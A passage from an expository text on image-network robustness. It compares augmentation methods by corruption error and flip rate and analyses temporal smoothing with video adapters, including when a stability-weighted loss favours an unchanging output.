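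Stylized ImageNet contains photographs repainted in the style of artworks. AutoAugment searches for good combinations of image operations. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels, Manifold Mixup does the same with internal features, and CutMix and Puzzle Mix combine parts of different pictures.

The rank correlation between high ImageNet-C accuracy and low mFR is 0.37 across all ten networks, but 0.73 without the adversarially trained one. The measured correlation therefore depends heavily on which training methods a study includes.

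Mixup and AugMix have the same clean accuracy, 77.5%, and their accuracies on corrupted images differ by only 2.1 points, but their mFRs differ by 18.8. Compared with standard training, Mixup achieved most of AugMix's gain in corruption accuracy but almost none of its gain in stability. With the noise types left out of both benchmarks, Mixup raised corruption accuracy from 42.3% to 48.4% but slightly worsened mFR, from 57.8 to 58.7.

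NoisyMix also equals AutoAugment on clean images and is well ahead on both other scores. NoisyMix trains with noise, so part of its lead over AugMix on ImageNet-C comes from the noise corruptions. Without them, the lead shrinks from 4.0 points to 1.9, but NoisyMix still has the lower mFR, 29.7 against 37.2.

AugMix and NoisyMix both improved corruption accuracy and reduced flips without losing clean accuracy, and both directly penalise disagreement between predictions. Most methods that only vary the labelled training pictures improved corruption accuracy but did little to reduce flips. Patch Uniform, which adds noise to random parts of the training pictures, is an exception. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, it lowered mCE from 80.6 to 74.3 and mFR from 57.2 to 45.3, while clean error rose from 23.9% to 24.5%. Flips fell most under noise, but also fell by about a fifth under both kinds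 of blur.

A method can also reduce error on corrupted or clean images without making predictions steadier. Adding Stylized ImageNet to AugMix lowered mCE from 68.4 to 64.9 but raised mFR from 37.4 to 38.9 and clean error by 2.8 points. On CIFAR-10, averaged over four network designs, AutoAugment cut error on corrupted images from 29.0% to 26.0% but left the flip probability at 4.3%. CutMix lowered clean error from 5.4% to 5.0% but raised the flip probability to 5.2%.

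### Averaging over video frames

On video, a program can also steady its answers without retraining the network, by averaging the class probabilities over several frames. In the following invented example, a beagle is in view until frame 12 and a cat replaces it at frame 13. The network makes one mistake, at frame 6. The program averages the current frame with the four before it and labels the picture "beagle" if the result is above 0.5:

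| Frame | Network's probability of "beagle" | Five-frame average | Label without averaging | Label with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.90 | beagle | beagle |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.76 | cat (wrong) | beagle |
| 7 to 10 | 0.9 | 0.76 | beagle | beagle |
| 11 and 12 | 0.9 | 0.90 | beagle | beagle |
| 13 | 0.1 | 0.74 | cat | beagle (wrong) |
| 14 | 0.1 | 0.58 | cat | beagle (wrong) |
| 15 | 0.1 | 0.42 | cat | cat |

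Averaging removes the mistake at frame 6 but delays the "cat" label by two frames. It reduces label changes from three to one but increases errors from one to two. This is called over-smoothing, which means the output changes less than the scene does.

With recorded video, the program can average over the current frame, the two before it and the two after it. At frame 13, the average covers frames 11 to 15 and comes to 0.42, so every label in the example is right. A live program would have to wait for frames 14 and 15 before it could answer. Shankar and colleagues write that online smoothing "isn't nearly as effective" as smoothing a recording, though their main text gives no measurements of the difference.

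### Adapters that decide how much to smooth

A fixed average treats a mistake and a real change in the same way. Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Video Models*, instead train small add-on networks, called adapters, to decide how much to smooth. The original image network stays frozen. Each adapter replaces an internal value z with

z̃ₜ = β zₜ + (1 − β) z̃ₜ₋₁

where z̃ₜ₋₁ is the smoothed value from the previous frame. If β is 1, there is no smoothing, and if β is 0, the value never changes. A controller compares the current frame and features with the previous ones and chooses β separately for each value. In a further version, the adapter can take old values from neighbouring positions, so that features can follow a moving object.

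Dutson and colleagues define stability as minus the expected total difference between successive outputs. Corruption robustness is minus the expected total difference between the outputs on corrupted frames and the correct outputs. Their training loss for τ frames combines the two:

Σ δ(ŷₜ, yₜ) + λ Σ δ(ŷₜ, ŷₜ₊₁)

Here ŷₜ is the output for corrupted frame t, yₜ is the correct output, δ is a distance, and λ is the weight of stability. The second sum counts real changes in the scene as instability, so an output that never changes has a perfect stability score. Whether that trivial solution also has the lowest total loss depends on λ, as two eight-frame sequences show:

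| Correct outputs | Loss if the output is always correct | Loss if the output stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2λ | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | λ | 7 |

In the first sequence, the correct output has the lower loss only if λ is below ½. The same limit holds in general. Moving one output a distance d away from the truth adds d to the first sum and reduces the second by at most 2λd, because each output has at most two neighbours. If λ is above τ − 1, which is 7 for eight-frame clips, repeating the first output always has the lowest loss. When Dutson and colleagues set λ to 8 with clips of this length, the output stopped changing.

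The argument also applies to class labels if δ is 1 for different labels and 0 for equal ones. In the beagle example, the loss is 1 + 3λ without averaging and 2 + λ with it, so averaging lowers the loss only if λ is above ½.

Over-smoothing can still occur in practice when λ is below ½, because a limited adapter may be unable to produce the correct output. In tests on sharpening detail in ordinary video, adapters without a controller lost picture quality as they became more stable. Adapters with a controller and access to neighbouring positions cut frame-to-frame variation by up to about 35% while improving quality. Smoothing with a fixed β reduced both the stability and the picture quality of a noise-removal network. That network predicts the noise in each frame, which is unrelated to the previous frame's noise, so averaging the predictions left more noise in the picture.

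Dutson and colleagues then applied five corruptions to three tasks: sharpening, noise removal and depth estimation. None of these tasks is classification, so the results concern the size of changes in the output and not flips. Instability fell in all 15 combinations. Quality, by the main measure for each task, improved in ten, stayed the same in one and got worse in four. Three of those four were in depth estimation with the model Depth Anything v2:

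| Corruption | Depth error, original | Depth error, with adapters | Instability, original | Instability, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing patches | 0.070 | 0.070 | 9.89 | 4.73 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.052 | 0.057 | 7.76 | 4.75 |
| Missing frames | 0.065 | 0.050 | 14.17 | 4.91 |
| JPEG compression | 0.057 | 0.065 | 7.32 | 4.92 |
| Random black and white pixels | 0.047 | 0.056 | 6.83 | 4.98 |

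Dutson and colleagues say that quality dropped notably only in noise removal with missing frames. But depth error also rose by 14% under JPEG compression and by 19% with random black and white pixels, although the output became steadier. A second measure of depth accuracy changed much less in those cases.

The adapters had trained on each corruption and the original networks had not, so these comparisons mix the effect of smoothing with that of familiarity. A test with simulated rain separates them. It used a noise-removal network and measured quality in decibels, where higher is better:

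| Version | Quality in rain | Instability in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 21.4 | 151.8 |
| Frozen network with adapters trained on rain | 28.6 | 57.9 |
| Network fine-tuned on rain, no adapters | 32.2 | 70.8 |
| Network and adapters trained together on rain | 32.6 | 58.3 |

Training on rain without adapters more than halved the instability. Much of the gain in stability therefore came from handling the corruption better. Adding adapters reduced instability by a further 18% but improved quality by only 0.4 decibels. The results for snow followed the same pattern.
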